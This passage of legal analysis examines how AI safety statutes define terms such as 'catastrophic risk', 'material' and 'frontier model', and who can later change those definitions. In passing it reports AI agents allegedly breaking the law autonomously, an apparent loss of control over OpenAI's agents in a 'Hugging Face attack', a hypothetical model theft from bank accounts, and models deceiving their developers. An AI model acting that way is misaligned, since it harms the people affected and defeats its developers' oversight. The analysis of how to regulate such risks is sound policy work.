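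To sue under the UCL as private plaintiffs, the four nonprofits must first show that they "lost money or property" because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it wasn't just preparing to sue. The nonprofits would need to show that they diverted staff time in this way in response to the companies' conduct.

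The nonprofits would then have to identify an unlawful or unfair practice. They say AI systems are "autonomously breaking the law", but most crimes require knowledge or intent. California's computer crime statute has no clause like the one in SB 53 that treats a model's conduct as if a human had committed it, so the nonprofits would probably have to prove what the companies knew. A 2025 California law, AB 316, would partly help them because it bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

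A plaintiff could also use SB 53 to argue that the companies' conduct was "unfair" under the UCL. Some California courts require an unfairness claim to rest on a public policy that appears in a specific law, and SB 53's findings describe a policy of guarding against catastrophic risk. The companies would reply that the legislature chose transparency over a ban. They could also ask the judge to leave the issue to legislators, as California courts sometimes do when a UCL suit raises complex questions of economic policy.

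The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that AI's future has about a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly". A risk that large would be material on any reading. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, while SB 53's definition concerns the risk from a particular developer's frontier models. To use his estimate, a plaintiff would have to show how much of that risk came from Anthropic's own work.

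California gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so the companies' first responses in both cases were not yet due on December 5. The companies will probably begin by arguing that the complaints don't describe a legal violation even if every allegation is true. The judge would then have to decide what "unfair", "nuisance" and "lost money or property" cover before anyone presents evidence about the agents or their logs.

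## Writing a definition that keeps its meaning

When legislators write a law, they can prevent many of these disputes by deciding who will settle the meaning of each important word. They also decide how easily that meaning can change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes US export controls from the 1990s that defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

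The drafter's main choices leave later disputes to different people:

| Choice | Example | Who settles a later dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the statute | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, by amending the number |
| A general standard | A "material" risk | A judge |
| A standard with examples | A significant change "such as" releasing a model's weights | A judge, guided by the examples |
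| Express delegation | "As the Secretary defines by regulation" | The agency, within limits that a judge enforces |
| Automatic updating | Performance equal to that of a 2024 model | Whoever makes the comparison, then a judge |
| An outside standard | "Generally accepted auditing standards" | The body that writes the standard, or a judge if no such body exists |

### Numbers, standards and examples

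A numerical threshold works well when companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and outsiders can check the total. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for how dangerous it is. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and those models start to fall below a fixed threshold. SB 53's casualty threshold will remain useful longer because it directly measures the deaths legislators wanted to prevent.

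A general standard can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but companies have to guess how a judge will apply it. Developers also generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, so a standard based on capabilities can work for a duty that begins when a company releases a model, but not for one that begins before training.

Examples make a standard clearer without making it rigid. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a version of the vetoed bill that listed three kinds of "critical harm" and then added other grave harms "of comparable severity". Judges usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items, but they can disagree about what those items have in common. The drafters told judges to compare severity. Congress gave no such instruction in the supply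 chain statute, and judges split over whether "otherwise manipulate" required ill intent, as "sabotage" does. Adding "whether or not with hostile intent" would have settled the question.

### Definitions that change without an amendment

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared new models with those of 2024 on commonly used benchmarks, which would have covered efficient new models without any action by the legislature. But developers tend to abandon a benchmark once most models get near-perfect scores, so by 2030 there might be no common test for comparing a new model with one from 2024.

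A definition can also update automatically if it depends on what regulators already know. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it isn't on a list the EPA maintains, so the category changes whenever the list does. Drafters could similarly define a frontier model as one whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, but they would still have to specify who decides when a model is understood, and by what process.

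A statute can leave technical detail to experts by citing outside standards, but only if those standards exist. Illinois requires annual audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) considers this too vague to guarantee useful audits, particularly because each developer pays its own auditor and could choose a lenient one. The Illinois act does not expressly give any agency the power to fill in the details.

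The drafter should also say which edition of an outside text applies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a reference to a particular section of another statute normally adopts that section as it stood when the reference was enacted, while a reference to a general body of law follows later changes. Letting a private group rewrite the standard later is riskier, because the Court struck down a law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Naming a fixed edition avoids that risk, though the legislature then has to update the reference.

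### Who could redefine the terms in California

Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a new Frontier Model Division would have updated the definition of "covered model" by regulation every year from 2027. It could have changed two thresholds, 10^26 operations for training a model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning one. The division would have had to aim the definition at the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

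Only the legislature could have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing halved every two years. Ignoring inflation, a model would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million in 2028, and 1.6 × 10^27 in 2032. Even if the division had lowered its own threshold, models that cost less than $100 million would have remained outside the definition.

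The final bill let the state's Government Operations Agency update the numbers and kept the original ones in force until it did. This was good drafting, because the term would still have had a definition if the regulation were late.

An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General, who would have sued companies under the law, redefine "large developer" and so decide which companies could be sued. The enacted law gives no one that power. Legislators don't have to follow the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, so California's definitions will keep their meaning until legislators vote to change them, even if advances in the technology make them outdated. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published its first recommendations.

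### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says the sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing a bill.

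They borrowed most of their definitions from the states but made some changes, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies. They left "single incident" out of the definition of "catastrophic risk", so a model's theft of $1.2 billion from 600,000 bank accounts could qualify without any argument about whether the thefts were one incident. They also removed the requirement of actual harm from the definition of "critical safety incident", but left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

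The Commerce Department could have made rules to carry out these provisions, including criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial". From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have recommended changes to the key definitions each year. Bullock thinks federal rulemaking would be a major improvement on the state laws, but warns against relying on it to fill gaps. For example, the draft was unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, and a court might not let the agency invent a penalty.

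The preemption clause would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office describes these as laws "specifically targeting" development, which sounds narrower because a law can regulate development in practice without targeting it.

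Some commentators thought the clause would reach only the three frontier AI laws and others like them. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly, by asking what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Read that way, the clause would also block California's training-data law, and perhaps child-safety laws that chatbot companies can satisfy only by changing how they train their models. If the sponsors wanted to displace only the three laws, they could have listed the duties in those laws.

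### The FRONTIER Act

They did roughly that in their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) restores "single incident" and, for weapons, replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Lawyers would then argue about what the public can find instead of which expert the legislators meant.

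Under the bill, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning enough to recognize it, unless the company persuaded a court that it hadn't lost control of its agents.

Two of the definitions need repair. The operations that count toward the 10^26 threshold include those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any "other substantial modification". But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a *frontier* model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights takes almost no computing, and only a model that is already a frontier model can undergo such a modification. A court would probably ignore the bill's definition here and give the phrase its ordinary meaning. The drafters could avoid the problem by using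 a different phrase for training.

The more serious problem is that the bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop using a model that presents such a risk. A catastrophic risk is already a chance of some future disaster, so a model with a material risk today arguably presents a "present" one, even if the disaster is ten years away. A judge would probably reject that reading because it makes "imminent" redundant. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so the Secretary's reading would control in the meantime. A provisional order could last 45 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying it. A time limit in the definition, such as harm likely within 90 days, would make the power much clearer.

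The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set criteria for "substantial modification", and courts would have to respect reasonable ones. The Under Secretary would have no similar power over "material risk" or "serious injury". The Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks might partly make up for this, since a rule could specify which risks developers' frameworks must assess.

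The Under Secretary could also raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this restriction. The restriction protects smaller companies from a sudden expansion of the law. It also prevents the Under Secretary from responding if developers learn to build dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, although under the bill thresholds should account for more efficient algorithms.

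The wording also leaves unclear whether an increase is measured from the number in the statute or from the current threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later wanted to reduce it to 5 × 10^26, the new threshold would still be higher than the number in the statute, but a developer would call the change a decrease. One more sentence could settle which comparison applies.

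The preemption clause covers state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors say in their summary that they aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But California's obligations have applied since January 2026, so the state would argue that they aren't new. A developer would answer that Congress forbade states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, and that "new" means additional to the federal duties. Both readings are plausible, and a judge who distrusts legislative history might give the summary no weight.

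This clause may not survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave in force any state law more protective than the federal one. The sponsors had not released the full text by November 29. They will need to explain how courts should decide which law is more protective, because a state can be stricter than Congress on audits and more lenient on reporting deadlines.

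LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to House committees the day it was introduced. Neither chamber had passed it by early December. If Congress doesn't enact it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three ways to write "material"

Suppose Congress enacts California's definition of catastrophic risk. In 2029 the Commerce Department issues a regulation under which a risk is "material" if the yearly chance of the disaster is at least 0.01 percent. A developer whose model carries a 0.02 percent risk sues. The result would depend on which of these clauses Congress had written:

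1. "'Catastrophic risk' means a foreseeable and material risk that..." The act doesn't define "material" or mention regulations.
2. "A risk is material if the chance of the harm in any 12-month period is at least 0.1 percent."
3. "The Secretary shall define 'material' by regulation, considering the likelihood and severity of the harm, and may not set the minimum yearly chance below 0.001 percent or above 1 percent. While no such regulation is in effect, a risk is material if a reasonable developer would consider it important in deciding whether to release the model."

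Under the first clause, the court would interpret "material" for itself and give the department's number only Skidmore weight. It might agree that this developer's risk is material without accepting 0.01 percent as the cutoff for everyone. A general power to make rules "to carry out this Act" would help the department, but courts haven't settled by how much.

The second clause would defeat the regulation, because an agency can't replace Congress's number with its own. The department could still influence how developers estimate the chance of a disaster, which is largely a factual matter. That influence could be considerable, since nobody can precisely calculate the chance of something that has never happened. Two honest experts might put the same risk at 0.02 and 0.2 percent. With a number in the statute, disputes would therefore be about whose estimate to believe rather than what "material"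 means.

The department would probably win under the third clause. The court would check only that 0.01 percent lies within the permitted range and that the department considered likelihood and severity and explained its choice.

Suppose a new administration raises the cutoff to 1 percent in 2031. Under the first clause, courts would give the department's view less weight because it had changed, and an appellate court's earlier reading of the statute would still bind the courts below it. Under the second, only Congress could change the definition. Under the third, the court would probably uphold the new number if the department gave good reasons for it, and the developer's 0.02 percent risk would no longer be material. Express delegation therefore does more to protect the agency's reading than to keep the definition stable. A drafter who wants more stability can narrow the range or require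 new evidence before each change.

### The nondelegation objection

The developer could also argue that the third clause is unconstitutional because it gives the Secretary a choice that belongs to Congress. This argument has rarely succeeded. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

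Justice Neil Gorsuch would enforce the doctrine more strictly. He wrote in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Deciding how much risk of mass death a company may create looks more like a policy decision than a detail. But the Court kept its lenient test in the 2025 case about phone subsidies, so a challenge to the third clause would probably fail.

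The danger grows with the power Congress delegates. Congress can give an agency little or no guidance on defining a minor technical term, but it must give substantial guidance for rules that could affect the whole economy. It could safely let the Secretary define "fine-tuning" without instructions, but not "catastrophic risk", particularly in a law that lets the Secretary shut down a model.

Congress could delegate so narrowly that an agency can change only the number of operations. The agency then couldn't respond if computing power stopped being a useful measure, as happened with supercomputers. If Congress instead lets the agency set any "technical conditions" it likes, and the agency switches to capability tests ten years later, a developer could argue under the major questions doctrine that Congress never clearly authorized so large a change. Congress can reduce both risks by naming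 the kinds of test the agency may use, including capability tests, and saying when it may switch.

The last sentence of the third clause provides a partial fallback if a court strikes down the Secretary's power to define "material". No regulation would then be in effect, so the reasonable-developer test would apply. Judges would decide what "material" means, but the rest of the act could keep working.
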